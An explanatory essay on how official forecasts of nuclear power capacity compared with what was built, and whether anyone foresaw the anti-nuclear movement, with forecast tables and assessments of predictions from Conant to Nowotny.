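# Unforeseen Social Responses to Technology: From Radioactivity to Nuclear Power to the Environmental Movement

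## What is the sequence, and what is it supposed to show?

Nuclear power is electricity made with the heat of splitting atoms. It grew out of the discovery of radioactivity in 1896 and the atomic bombs of 1945. The first power stations opened in the 1950s, and governments and industry expected reactors to supply most electricity by 2000. But in the 1970s, protest against reactors spread through North America and Western Europe, much of it part of a new environmental movement, and construction slowed or stopped in several countries. The United States ended the century with 98 gigawatts of nuclear capacity, compared with 1,200 in a federal forecast cited by the American Academy of Arts and Sciences.

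This history is used to argue that someone could foresee a technology and still miss the social response to it. A physicist in 1896 who had somehow guessed at reactors, the argument goes, would still not have guessed that crowds would one day march against them. *Discoveries unintended consequences and the values of science*, from the American Institute of Physics, makes the more modest point that nobody immediately pictured nuclear waste or nuclear medicine when Marie Curie named radioactivity. A protest movement, unlike nuclear waste, does not follow from the physics, so a forecaster who reasons only from the technology will miss it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) makes a similar criticism of recent scenarios of artificial intelligence, in which the technology spreads through a largely passive population.

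According to the argument, forecasters leave out the social response, which is whatever publics, movements, courts and governments do about a technology apart from buying or not buying it.

### The physics in brief

Radioactivity is the spontaneous breakdown of unstable atomic nuclei, which emit particles or rays. Nobody can say when a particular atom will decay, but a large number of identical atoms decays at a predictable rate. The half-life is the time in which half of them break down. If the half-life is T, the fraction left after a time t is (1/2)^(t/T), so about a thousandth remains after ten half-lives. The half-life is eight days for iodine-131, about 29 years for strontium-90, and about 24,000 years for plutonium-239. Radioactive material can therefore be a problem for weeks or for longer than any institution has lasted.

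Fission is the splitting of a heavy nucleus into two lighter ones. When a nucleus of uranium-235 absorbs a neutron, it usually splits, releasing energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split further nuclei in a chain reaction. The reaction runs steadily if an average of exactly one neutron from each fission causes another fission, and it grows if the average is higher. A kilogram of uranium-235 that fissions completely gives off as much heat as burning nearly 3,000 tonnes of coal.

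A nuclear reactor holds the chain reaction at a steady level. Rods of neutron-absorbing material slide in and out of the core to control the reaction, a coolant (usually water) carries the heat away, and steam drives a turbine as it would in a coal plant. A large reactor supplies about one gigawatt (GW), the usual unit of installed capacity, which is the most power that plants can deliver at once. The fuel in an ordinary power reactor is too dilute to explode like a bomb. The danger comes from the fragments of the split atoms, which are intensely radioactive and keep producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If cooling fails, that heat can melt the core.

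Fallout is radioactive material that settles from the air after a nuclear explosion. The heaviest particles come down within hours, near the site. Finer ones can rise into the upper atmosphere, circle the earth and descend over months or years, far from the country that set off the bomb. The strontium-90 in fallout behaves chemically like calcium, so it passes from grass to cows to milk, and from milk into growing bones.

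Radiation harms tissue through the energy it deposits there, and *Energy Realpolitik* (2008) notes that some kinds penetrate deep into the body. The absorbed dose is the energy deposited per unit mass of tissue, and one gray is one joule per kilogram. Safety rules use a weighted unit, the sievert, because some kinds of radiation do more damage than others for the same energy and some organs are more sensitive. Natural sources give the average person two to three thousandths of a sievert a year, while a few sieverts at once can kill. At very low doses, any extra cancers are too few to distinguish from those that would have occurred anyway. Regulators generally assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, so that even the smallest dose carries some risk. Under that assumption, a tiny dose to a whole population still implies some deaths, though nobody can identify the victims.

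### From 1896 to 1979

- 1896: Henri Becquerel, a French physicist, finds that uranium compounds give off penetrating rays of their own accord.
- 1938: In Berlin the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann find that uranium yields a much lighter element after they bombard it with neutrons. The physicists Lise Meitner and Otto Robert Frisch explain the result as fission.
- 1942: A team in Chicago under Enrico Fermi runs the first controlled chain reaction.
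- 1945: The United States tests an atomic bomb in New Mexico in July and destroys Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August.
- 1954: Fallout from an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific contaminates the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and the tests become a public issue.
- Mid-1950s: The first nuclear power stations start up in the Soviet Union and Britain. Bauer (1995), in *Resistance to new technology and its effects on nuclear power*, dates them to 1955–6; other histories begin with the small Soviet plant at Obninsk, in 1954.
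- 1962: The American biologist Rachel Carson publishes *Silent Spring*, a book about the damage that pesticides do.
- 1970: Americans hold the first Earth Day, a national day of rallies and teaching about pollution and the environment.
- 1979: Part of a reactor core melts at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The containment building holds nearly all of the radioactive material.

In this chronology, the environmental movement means the organised campaigns against pollution and damage to nature from the 1960s on. A movement to conserve land and wildlife was already decades old.

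The order of these events does not show that one caused the next. *Silent Spring* was about pesticides and Earth Day was about pollution of every sort, so an account that runs from Becquerel to Earth Day has to connect radioactivity to environmentalism. The usual link is fallout. Scientific American's *The Rise of Nuclear Fear* asserts that dread of atomic weapons and their fallout helped to launch environmentalism and later influenced the fear of reactors. The account must also connect the protests to the reactors that were never built. Without that link, the sequence shows only that the movement and nuclear power's disappointments happened in the same decades.

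### What a forecast is a forecast of

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population or a market, and a forecast of diffusion states how much of it there will be by a given date. Energy technologies tend to follow an S-shaped path, which *Tipping elements and climate-economic shocks* (2016) describes as gradual introduction, then exponential growth, then a levelling off as the market fills. A diffusion model turns that shape into a formula. The commonest is the logistic curve:

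N(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − t₀)))

N(t) is the amount in use at time t, K is the ceiling at which growth stops, r sets the pace of growth, and t₀ is the date when use reaches half the ceiling. The forecaster picks the values of K, r and t₀ that best fit the early years, then uses the resulting curve to predict later years. Growth from 10% to 90% of the ceiling takes about 4.4/r years, or 22 years if r is 0.2 per year.

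The formula has no term for the public, but this may not be an omission. *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century* (2024), which fits logistic curves to energy use, argues that the data, and therefore the curve, already reflect environmentalists' past actions and the public's awareness. In its view, only something unprecedented, such as a major war or the mastery of nuclear fusion, would make the forecast wrong. If that is right, a social response makes a forecast wrong only when it is new or much stronger than any in the data the forecaster used.

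Besides curve-fitting, the American Academy of Arts and Sciences lists other forecasting methods: extrapolating from the present, modeling many interacting variables, and taking government and industry targets at face value. It adds that many forecasts serve an agenda. For example, a projection of fast-growing demand can be used to press for new power plants. An official who publishes such a projection may have private views on public opposition and good reason to leave them out. The absence of a protest movement from a forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecasters never considered one.

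Predictions about a technology also differ in what they forecast: the device (will anybody be able to build it, and when?), its adoption (who will use it, and how much?) or its social effects (what will change in how people live and govern themselves?). Jedlička separates the device from its adoption with an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which an invention opens a door and people then decide whether to walk through it. The social effects that follow are a separate question.

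Success in predicting one of these carries over poorly to the others. The historian Spencer Weart recounts in *Images of nuclear energy* (1991) that H. G. Wells used the phrase "atomic bomb" for the first time in a 1913 novel, which described a war in which such bombs left cities uninhabitable for generations. Wells predicted the device three decades ahead, which is remarkable. But the novel also predicted that atom-powered cars would be in general use (adoption) and that a world government of scientists would bring universal peace (effects), and neither happened.

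A social response is hard to place in this scheme because it is an effect of the technology that can also change the technology's trajectory, meaning how much of it people build, in what form, where, and at what cost. Bauer calls the process circular and treats public reaction as both cause and consequence. An economist forecasting a device's sales therefore needs the sociologist's forecast of the aftermath first, so the work can't pass in order from the engineer who forecasts the device to the economist and then the sociologist. Jedlička argues that people can even react to a technology they merely expect, and so alter it before it exists.

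A social response is also different from weak demand. Bauer distinguishes resistance from avoidance. An organised boycott counts as resistance, but failing to buy a product out of ignorance or lack of opportunity does not. With computers the line is often blurred, because people can take up some uses and decline others, and their reluctance shows in the sales figures. Nuclear power gives the public something closer to a yes-or-no choice. Reactors are bought by utilities and states rather than households, so citizens have to object through planning hearings, courts, elections or blockades.

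### Three claims in one example

Someone who cites the sequence as a lesson about forecasting is usually making three claims at once:

1. Nobody forecast the reaction.
2. The reaction changed the trajectory of nuclear power.
3. Such reactions are typical of technologies and cannot be forecast.

The claim that nobody forecast the reaction is about the written record, and whether it is true depends on whom "nobody" includes. It might mean the official bodies that published capacity figures, the nuclear industry, or everyone alive at the time. Bauer defines resistance as activity that surprises the innovators, so an outside observer could still have predicted it. The claim also depends on what counts as a forecast. A warning that people would fear radiation falls short of a forecast that they would organise, win in court and delay power stations.

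The claim that the reaction changed the trajectory is a causal one. It compares the actual history with a counterfactual in which the protests were absent and everything else was the same. The effect of the protests is the difference between the number of reactors that countries built and the number they would have built without the protests. The gap between reactors built and reactors forecast doesn't measure this effect, since a forecast can be too high for reasons unrelated to protest. A reaction is called binding if it alters the trajectory, and not if people only voice it, however loudly.

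The last claim is a generalisation, and its two halves are in tension. If binding reactions are typical, a forecaster can expect one, much as an insurer expects fires without knowing which houses will burn. The halves are consistent only if the regularity is coarse, so that some reaction is likely but its date, target and strength are unpredictable. Jedlička holds roughly this view, that the chance of a strong social response deserves to be taken seriously even though its timing and character remain hard to predict. Virmajoki (2022), in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future*, argues more radically that people in the present cannot conceive of some possible futures, and can conceive of others but cannot show them to be plausible. A wide margin of error helps with uncertainty about dates and strength, but is much less useful against an event that nobody can list in advance.

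Each of the three claims could be true without the other two. If the protests surprised every forecaster but utilities would have cancelled the same reactors anyway because of their cost, missing the protests did not make the forecasts less accurate. If the protests did stop the reactors but a critic had described them in advance, the fault lies with the planners who did not listen rather than with forecasting. Even if unforeseen protests did halt nuclear power, it might be an exception. If most technologies spread without any binding reaction, a forecaster who ignores the public will usually be right. Conversely, binding reactions might be common and unpredictable even if price alone stopped the reactors.

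The claims "cannot be forecast" and "nobody forecast it" are the most closely connected. If no method could have revealed the reaction, anyone who described it beforehand was guessing, but one lucky guess would make the second claim false without disproving the first. People fail to foresee many things they could have foreseen, so the absence of a forecast doesn't show that one was impossible, though that is the inference the example most invites.

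## What did forecasters expect of atomic energy, and how far off were they?

The earliest forecasts of atomic power came from scientists who had estimated the energy but did not know how to control its release. In 1903 the physicist Ernest Rutherford and the chemist Frederick Soddy, working together in Montreal, estimated that radioactive change releases at least 20,000 times as much energy as any chemical change, and perhaps a million times as much. In *The Interpretation of Radium* (1909), a book of popular lectures, Soddy imagined that people who controlled this energy could make deserts fertile and thaw the poles. That depended on controlling the rate of radioactive decay, which no one had been able to change. Gielecki and Hewlett, in *Commercial Nuclear Electric Power in the United States*, quote Rutherford making the same point in 1904, that enormous energies would become available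 if someone could control "the rate of disintegration of the radio elements".

H. G. Wells dropped Soddy's condition in *The World Set Free*, the atomic-bomb novel he wrote in 1913, published in 1914 and dedicated to Soddy's book. In the novel, a scientist learns to release atomic energy in 1933, and atomic engines enter industry in 1953, within a few years of the first real nuclear power stations. Wells had no physical grounds for either date, so the close match was luck. Atomic power also causes social turmoil in peacetime in the novel, but it does so because the new engines are cheap enough to ruin the coal industry and put miners out of work.

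Rutherford had meanwhile grown more doubtful. In September 1933 he told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who expected power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". This was a fair reading of the experiments at the time, in which physicists fired protons at nuclei, mostly missed, and spent far more energy than they released. Rutherford did not consider a reaction that would supply its own projectiles. The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard read a newspaper report of the speech and within weeks thought of a chain reaction carried by neutrons. Nine years later Fermi's team ran one in Chicago. Rutherford, the leading expert, had been wrong about whether such a device could work, but neither he nor Wells had forecast how many power stations would be built.

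### "Too cheap to meter"

The best-known forecast of nuclear power came in September 1954, when Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), told a gathering of science writers that their children would enjoy electricity "too cheap to meter". The AEC was the federal agency that then ran American nuclear research.

Strauss almost certainly meant fission, though defenders of the industry have long replied that he meant fusion, the joining of light nuclei, and so made no promise about fission reactors. The Atomic Industrial Forum, a trade association, made this argument in 1980. Strauss championed a secret AEC fusion programme that he could not mention in public, which would explain why the speech named no source for the cheap power. But Thomas Wellock, the historian of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), found no support for this reading in Strauss's papers. The NRC's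 *Too Cheap to Meter* recounts that the suggestions staff sent for the speech were about reactors and that the speech itself dwells on fission. When radio interviewers asked Strauss a few days later about the phrase and about commercial power from "atomic piles", meaning reactors, he repeated the prediction and said he hoped to live to see it come true. When he spoke publicly about fusion, in August 1955, he called it a very long-range prospect.

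Even so, the phrase is poor evidence of what the government or the industry expected. Strauss told the audience that his predictions were personal and that a serious government body ought not to indulge in them. Utilities disliked the phrase at once. The president of Cleveland's electric company called it "a myth", because fuel made up so little of a customer's bill. Gielecki and Hewlett report that construction typically accounts for 60 to 70% of the cost of each kilowatt-hour from a nuclear plant, so the electricity would be worth metering even if the fuel were free.

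### The American forecasts against the record

The AEC made most of the capacity forecasts in the table below. Time magazine reported its early forecast of 2 GW by 1960. *Nuclear Power Growth and Fuel Requirements, 1975-2000*, an article by Goodman and Krymm for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), gives the successive forecasts for 1980 and the AEC's 1974 range for 2000. Gielecki and Hewlett give the 1972 range. Oak Ridge National Laboratory recorded the 1975 figure, a low case from the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA), which had just taken over the AEC's research. The GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reported the 1979 figure, which is what the government expected just before the accident at Three Mile Island. The outcomes are from the Energy Information Administration's *Monthly Energy Review* (2018), which counts what plants can deliver in summer, a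 slightly stricter measure than installed capacity.

| Forecast made | Target year | Forecast (GW) | Built (GW) | Forecast ÷ built |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 1960 | 2 | 0.4 | 4.9 |
| 1962 | 1970 | 5 | 7.0 | 0.7 |
| 1962 | 1980 | 40 | 51.8 | 0.8 |
| 1964 | 1980 | 75 | 51.8 | 1.4 |
| 1966 | 1980 | 95 | 51.8 | 1.8 |
| 1967 | 1980 | 145 | 51.8 | 2.8 |
| 1970 | 1980 | 150 | 51.8 | 2.9 |
| 1972 | 1980 | 132 | 51.8 | 2.5 |
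| 1974 | 1980 | 102 | 51.8 | 2.0 |
| 1972 | 2000 | 825–1,500 | 97.9 | 8.4–15.3 |
| 1974 | 2000 | 850–1,400 | 97.9 | 8.7–14.3 |
| Undated | 2000 | 1,200 | 97.9 | 12.3 |
| 1975 | 2000 | 625 (low case) | 97.9 | 6.4 |
| 1979 | 2000 | 340 | 97.9 | 3.5 |

Forecasters sometimes overestimated nuclear power and sometimes underestimated it. The forecast for 1960 was five times too high, but the two from 1962 were too low, by 29% for 1970 and 23% for 1980. The 1962 forecast for 1980 was too low even though it took no account of protest and the anti-nuclear movement arose during the 18 years it covered. Its accuracy was partly luck, because the forecasters foresaw neither the rush of orders that began in the mid-1960s nor the collapse of orders a decade later, and these two mistakes partly cancelled out.

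The overestimates for 1980 began with that rush. At the end of 1967, Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, described how the AEC had raised its forecasts of 1980 capacity to keep up. The AEC forecast 40 GW in 1962, 60–90 GW in 1964, 80–110 GW in 1966 and 120–170 GW in 1967, and the top of each range tended to become the low end of the next. Utilities announced about 6 GW of new nuclear capacity in 1965 and 25 GW in the first nine and a half months of 1967. By that October, the plants running, under construction, ordered or announced totaled 58 GW, which was more than the country had in 1980.

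The 1966 orders were also a less reliable basis for forecasts than they seemed, because the manufacturers had been selling plants below cost. General Electric admitted in its annual report for 1966 that commitments made "to win customer acceptance of this new technology" were still hurting its earnings, and it stopped offering complete plants at a fixed price. Quoted equipment prices then rose, perhaps by as much as 30%. The Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal utility, had found nuclear power clearly cheaper than coal in 1966, but in June 1967 it called the comparison "about a standoff."

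When orders fell, the AEC did not lower its forecast to match. Nuclear plants' share of new generating commitments dropped from more than half in 1967 to about 15% in the first nine months of 1969, and 22 of the 53 large nuclear units on order were running late. Resources reported at the end of 1969 that the AEC expected the setback to pass and still forecast about 150 GW for 1980. The Atomic Industrial Forum, the industry's own association, had surveyed the utilities and forecast 113 GW, which was closer than the AEC's figure but still more than twice the outcome.

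The forecasts for 2000 look far worse than those for 1980, mostly because they covered more years. The 1967 forecast for 1980 was 2.8 times the actual figure, which means it overstated growth by about 8% a year over 13 years. A 1972 forecast of 1,200 GW for 2000 would have been 12 times the actual figure, an overstatement of about 9% a year over 28 years. By this measure, the 1974 forecast for 1980 was the worst of the three. It was only twice the actual figure, but it covered just six years, and by 1974 nearly every plant that could open in time was already on order or under construction.

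The origin of the 1,200 GW figure is uncertain. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences attributes it to the Energy Information Administration, but Congress created that agency only in 1977, and by early 1979 the government expected 340 GW. The figure probably dates from the early 1970s, because it is near the middle of the range in the Atomic Energy Commission's *Nuclear power 1973-2000* (1972). According to the Academy, the same forecast had capacity growing by almost 700 GW during the 1990s, which would have meant opening more than one large reactor a week for ten years, but capacity fell slightly over that decade.

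Forecasters had equally high expectations for nuclear power's share of electricity. NASA's *Power Produced by Nuclear Fission Reactors* (1974) repeated an estimate that nuclear power would equal or overtake fossil fuels by 2000. Nuclear power supplied 20% of American electricity in 2000.

Forecasts later switched again from too high to too low. Nuclear Engineering International (2005) reported that some of the Energy Information Administration's earlier projections for 2000 had been too low, chiefly for the United States. Reactors there had improved, running at 66% of their full output in 1990 and 88% in 2000, so they produced 31% more electricity from slightly less capacity. In its 2005 outlook, the agency projected 102.7 GW of US capacity in 2025, and Dalton (2025), in *US Continues To Operate Largest Fleet Of Commercial Nuclear Plants In World*, gives nearly 97 GW for 2024. The forecast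 was good but easy to make, because with hardly any new plants on the way, the agency had little to predict except retirements and upgrades.

### The forecasts for the world

In 1975, when the world had 92 GW of nuclear capacity, Goodman and Krymm forecast that it would "most likely" have 3,600 GW in 2000, and at most 5,300 GW. Five years later, the IAEA published a forecast by Krymm and Charpentier, in *Nuclear Power Development*, of 1,030 to 1,650 GW. Actual capacity in 2000 was about 350 GW, so the first forecast was about ten times the actual figure and the second was about three to five times.

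The two forecasts share an author, and the reduction from the first to the second shows how quickly opinion changed. Worldwide reactor orders had fallen from 52 in 1974 to 9 in 1978. Yet even the low end of the 1980 range required capacity to grow more than ninefold in two decades.

The errors in the national forecasts did not offset each other in the world total, partly because of the method Goodman and Krymm used. They relied on groups of national experts for the industrial democracies and on official targets for the planned economies. They filled gaps in the Soviet figures by assuming that the Soviet programme would keep its past relationship to the American one, so an overestimate for the United States also raised the Soviet estimate. They warned that adding up national forecasts is "somewhat questionable", and that a simple sum almost always ignores the effect of one country's plans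 on another's.

### What went into the numbers

Lane (1977), in *Consensus Forecast of U.S. Energy Supply and Demand to the Year 2000*, describes how American forecasters usually worked. They began with a forecast of how much electricity utilities would generate and converted it into the generating capacity needed. They subtracted the plants that would still be standing or were already on order, and assigned part of the remainder to nuclear power. As a formula:

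new nuclear capacity = s × [(1 + m) × D / (8,760 × f) − E]

D is the electricity generated in the target year, in gigawatt-hours, and 8,760 is the number of hours in a year. The load factor f is average demand divided by peak demand, m is the capacity that utilities keep in reserve, and E is the capacity already built or on order, minus retirements. The last term, s, is the share of new plants that will be nuclear.

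ERDA's 1975 projections used population, employment and productivity to estimate national output, and then used output to estimate demand for energy and electricity. Goodman and Krymm recall that before the 1973 oil crisis, forecasters firmly believed electricity use would keep growing by 7–8% a year until the end of the century. Growth slowed sharply soon after the crisis. The range between the AEC's high and low cases in 1974 covered only uncertainty about economic growth, efficiency and the importance of electricity.

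Forecasters could have accounted for public consent in the share s, but they generally set it by cost. After the oil price rise, Goodman and Krymm expected fuel for a nuclear plant to cost at most 4 mills (thousandths of a dollar) per kilowatt-hour, against 16 for oil. A plant running 65% of the time would save about $70 a year for each kilowatt of capacity, enough to repay its higher construction cost in three or four years. They concluded that, on economic grounds alone, nearly every large plant built to run around the clock after 1980 should be nuclear, until reactors made up 60% of capacity. Forecasters also checked whether there was enough uranium, and they expected breeder reactors, which make more fuel than they consume, to stretch the supply.

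Forecasters paid less attention to rival fuels. Glenn Seaborg, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, told President Kennedy in the letter accompanying the commission's *Civilian Nuclear Power* (1962) that the study had not tried to assess how major research might improve the economics of other energy sources.

Forecasters also borrowed from each other, and several forecasts that agree because they draw on the same source are not much better evidence than one. Lane lists averaging other people's forecasts as a standard method and takes the mean of two ERDA cases as the nuclear forecast.

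None of the AEC, ERDA or IAEA forecasts includes public consent as a separate term. This omission is understandable for the 1950s, when the politicians who complained about nuclear power mostly wanted more of it. *United States Civilian Nuclear Power Policy, 1954-1984* (Holl, Anders and Buck, 1986) describes a 1956 bill that would have required the AEC to build six large nuclear plants. The bill passed the Senate easily but failed in the House by twelve votes. In that year's election campaign, the Democrats attacked President Eisenhower for moving too slowly on nuclear power.

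By the mid-1970s, forecasters knew about the opposition to nuclear power but did not know how to account for it. Goodman and Krymm list "legal and public acceptance" among the causes of past delays, and place public attitudes, licensing and government commitment among the constraints that nobody could yet quantify. Still, their two forecasts contain a rough allowance for such constraints. The maximum of 5,300 GW assumes that every constraint peculiar to nuclear power disappears within ten years and that only cost matters. The likely figure of 3,600 GW does not make that assumption. The gap suggests that they expected these constraints, including public attitudes, to remove about a third of the capacity that cost alone would justify. The world built 93% less than the maximum, although some of that shortfall had nothing to do with the public.

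By contrast, the physicist Edward Teller treated public acceptance as something for the country to achieve, along with more coal and more domestic oil. His 1975 energy plan, which Lane summarises, lists "public acceptance of and greater use of nuclear energy" as one of the steps to take.

Krymm and Charpentier went furthest in recognising the public reaction, but they still left it out of their calculations. They argue that neither economics nor technical trouble can explain the fall in orders after 1974, and so attribute it to "human and political factors". They note that the authorities in one country would not let a finished and paid-for plant operate. But they say the causes of the opposition are outside their subject, and hope that public debate will become more rational. They base their short-term forecast on construction plans and their long-term forecast on governments' stated objectives,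 so public opposition could affect the forecast only after a government had changed its targets.

In 1979, just after Three Mile Island, the GAO quantified a version of the reaction against nuclear power. One of its scenarios assumed that the government would immediately stop issuing construction permits and that utilities would finish every plant that already had one. Capacity would then peak at 152 GW and stay there into the early 1990s. The United States had 100 GW in 1990. Even though the forecast assumed no new permits, it was about 50% too high, because utilities abandoned many of the plants they already had permission to build.

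## Did anyone foresee the reaction?

The official forecasters left public opposition out of their calculations, but other people predicted some of it, a few of them well before the protests of the 1970s. To predict the reaction fully, someone would have had to foresee who would object, to what, by what means, when, and with what effect. Predicting protest was harder in 1951, when no nuclear power station existed, than in 1976, when protesters were already occupying building sites.

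### Conant's speech of 1951

James B. Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, made the best-known early prediction in 1951, at the American Chemical Society's 75th-anniversary meeting in New York. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The Uneasy Marriage Between Science and Society*, he foresaw a "worried humanity" that would try "one political device after another" in the hope of leaving atomic energy behind. He expected neither an atomic holocaust nor a golden age of atomic abundance.

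Conant predicted that the great powers would narrowly avoid atomic war because their military advisers could never guarantee success. Agreements would then bring peace, with enough checks on armaments for countries to live without constant fear. People would also give up the "illusion of prosperity for all through the splitting of the atom", and solar power would replace atomic power.

These reasons make the speech a weaker forecast of the anti-nuclear movement than the quotation suggests. The political devices seem to be mostly arms agreements, and The Christian Science Monitor compares them to the arms talks of the 1970s. A treaty between governments is very different from residents fighting a power station. Conant expected atomic energy to disappoint, but neither the Monitor nor TIME, which summarised the speech, reports any prediction that citizens would organise against reactors.

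Among the other predictions that TIME lists, Conant was right that the world's great cities would escape atomic attack, that food production would rise enormously and that birth control would improve. But he expected oil and natural gas to be depleted by 2000, when the world produced about six times as much oil as in 1951. He expected people to stop burning the remaining coal and oil and turn them into chemicals instead. He also expected cheap power to make fresh water from the sea, turning coastal deserts into "garden spots" from about 1985.

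Conant's mistaken forecasts also weaken his prediction about atomic energy. He expected the world to run short of fossil fuel but manage without reactors because solar power would be cheap. Solar power was not cheap in 2000. Without cheap solar power, a world with no oil or gas would have had a strong reason to build reactors, whatever people felt about them. Conant had favoured solar energy for years. The Harvard Crimson called it "long a pet theory of his" when he repeated the forecast in lectures in Germany.

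### The warnings of 1963

By 1963 Consolidated Edison, New York's electric utility, had applied to build a one-gigawatt nuclear plant at Ravenswood in Queens, with five million people living or working within five miles. That February a few hundred residents came through sleet and snow to a meeting about the plant and applauded every speaker who opposed it. *Containing the Atom*, an official history of nuclear regulation, recounts the testimony that the company's chairman, Harland Forbes, gave Congress in April (Walker, 1992). Forbes thought wider opposition unlikely because the public now accepted nuclear plants "as a matter of course", but the opponents of the plant eventually won.

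The day after Forbes testified, David Lilienthal, the AEC's first chairman, told the same committee that he "would not dream of living in the Borough of Queens" if it had a large reactor. He had once been an optimist. The Harvard Crimson's *Lilienthal Calls for Optimism, Hits Fear in Speech on Atomic Energy* reports an earlier lecture in which he rejected a "Cult of Doom" and complained that the word "atom" made Americans think only of the bomb. In 1963 he argued that the AEC had overstated the need for nuclear power and understated how much its hazards set it apart from other energy sources.

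One congressman suggested that oil interests had influenced Lilienthal. In November an AEC commissioner and three allies of the industry called in the press to rebut Lilienthal. In his journal, he called this a "stupid, reckless stunt" and predicted that the AEC would hear more misgivings about how it protected the public. He was right about what people would object to, including the AEC's conduct, but he did not predict an organised movement or say what it might achieve.

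People inside the industry came closer to foreseeing the reaction. In June 1963 the trade journal Nucleonics Week warned that without public acceptance "there will be no nuclear power". In November John Simpson, a vice-president of the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse, said that continued attacks could put so much pressure on legislators, administrators and utilities that they would become reluctant to support atomic power. Walker finds that by 1971 some utilities were choosing conventional plants because they feared protests and licensing delays. Simpson had described how protest could reduce the number of reactors eight years before this effect was visible, though he gave no date and did not mention the courts.

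Simpson also called the attacks "ill-informed, emotional or highly motivated", and most of the industry agreed that the solution was to give the public more information. The AEC agreed too, but it was responsible for both promoting and regulating reactors. Its head of public information, Duncan Clark, wrote in July 1963 that doing nothing would delay public acceptance of reactors in populated areas, while doing too much would let critics say that the AEC cared more about promotion than regulation. The AEC expanded its exhibits, talks and publications. It also renamed the "maximum credible accident" the "design basis accident".

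Opinion polls gave the industry some reason for confidence. In 1956, 69% of Americans in one survey said they would not be afraid of a nuclear plant in their community. In 1965, 60.5% of people polled in Buchanan, New York, which already had a reactor, were favourable and 3% were negative. Even so, in January 1966 Chauncey Starr, who headed the reactor builder Atomics International, said the industry was dismayed to find public acceptance "such a major obstacle".

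### The accident study

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) had itself given the public one of the strongest reasons for alarm. In 1957 it published *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, known as WASH-740, which estimated that the worst possible accident at a typical reactor could cause up to 3,400 deaths, 43,000 injuries and $7 billion in property damage. The study's official abstract described such an accident as "extremely unlikely", but critics could quote the death toll, and the study offered no equally memorable number for the odds. TIME later judged that the study had probably turned more people against nuclear plants than any critic's argument.

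In 1965 an update raised the estimates to 45,000 deaths, 100,000 injuries and $17 billion, according to the Environment & Society Portal's *The Brookhaven Report (WASH-740)*. The AEC did not release the update's papers until 1973. WASH-740 studied physical damage and did not forecast public reaction, but the delay suggests that officials expected the new figures to frighten people.

### Seaborg's opposite forecast

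Glenn Seaborg, the chemist who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission from 1961 to 1971, expected concern for the environment to help nuclear power. The Commission's *Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Energy* (1970) reprints the case he made to Congress in October 1969. He projected that American generating capacity, then 325 GW, would reach about 1,500 GW by 2000. If coal supplied all of it, power stations would burn ten million tons a day, which would take 100,000 railway cars to deliver. Reactors would need about three tons of fissionable material a day, and he expected people who cared about clean air to come to prefer them because they produced no smoke.

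Seaborg did predict protest. He expected "continuous agitation", then compromise between reasonable environmentalists and engineers, and in the long run "more nuclear power and a healthier environment". He also thought power cuts would change the public mood. He said the anger of people trapped in stalled subways and dark skyscrapers would far exceed any complaints about the environment.

This was a reasonable forecast in 1969. Larry Bogart, who became a prominent opponent of reactors, had at first favoured them as a remedy for air pollution. Walker cites a May 1970 poll in Washington state in which only 6% of people strongly opposed nuclear plants, while 38% strongly opposed plants burning fossil fuel. But many critics asked whether reactors were safe, and whether the AEC could be trusted to say so, rather than how reactors compared with coal. The shortages that Seaborg expected to win the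 public over did not occur, partly because demand grew much more slowly than he assumed. The country had about 810 GW of capacity in 2000, little more than half his figure.

Seaborg may have been less confident in private. In September 1969 AEC commissioners had faced their critics at a public meeting in Vermont, and one of them called it an "utter disaster". Afterwards Stanley Schneider, who worked on Seaborg's staff, concluded that the AEC was "in deep trouble with the public". The head of an agency that promotes reactors could hardly tell Congress the same thing, so his testimony was advocacy as well as a forecast.

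### Weinberg and Nowotny

Protest was well under way by July 1972, when Alvin Weinberg, the director of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, published an article in *Science* about nuclear energy and social institutions. He wrote that nuclear engineers had made a "Faustian bargain" with society. They offered an inexhaustible source of energy, and in return society would have to maintain institutions vigilant and long-lived enough to look after reactors and their waste. Weinberg had identified a real objection, that the waste would outlast any government responsible for it, but he was stating what nuclear power would require and did not forecast that the public would refuse. In *Nuclear Energy*, an essay written after the accident at Three Mile Island, he says he had been "comfortable with the record of nuclear energy" until then.

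The sociologist Helga Nowotny made more specific predictions in *Social Aspects of the Nuclear Power Controversy* (1976), a study for a joint project of the International Atomic Energy Agency and a research institute near Vienna. She begins by observing that the opposition had surprised many nuclear scientists. Most of the study describes a movement that already existed. It included farmers and other residents near proposed sites, a large middle-class following, and scientists who supplied the arguments and carried them from one local fight to the next.

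Nowotny expected local opposition to fade where construction slowed, and to grow if there was a serious accident or if planners kept announcing sites to unprepared communities. She thought the wider movement's growth would depend on whether it could connect its concern for the distant future to existing ideologies and organisations. That is roughly what happened in West Germany, where the Greens became a national party in 1980 with opposition to nuclear power among their main causes.

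Nowotny also explained why the industry's remedy of providing more information was failing. People judge technical advice partly by who gives it and whether it supports what they already think, so more information from an interested party tends to sharpen a conflict. Opponents can weaken the experts' authority just by raising doubts, without equal evidence. Polls, which had reassured the industry, are a poor guide to whether a movement will succeed.

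### Scoring the predictions

In the table below, "right" marks a specific prediction that came true and "partly" marks one that was vague or only half true. "Seen" means the forecaster was describing something already happening, and a dash means no prediction.

| Prediction | Who? | To what? | By what means? | When? | With what effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conant, 1951 | – | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
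| Lilienthal, 1963 | Seen | Right | – | – | – |
| Simpson, 1963 | Partly | – | Right | – | Right |
| Seaborg, 1969 | Seen | Seen | Seen | – | Wrong |
| Weinberg, 1972 | – | Seen | – | – | – |
| Nowotny, 1976 | Seen | Seen | Seen | Partly | Partly |

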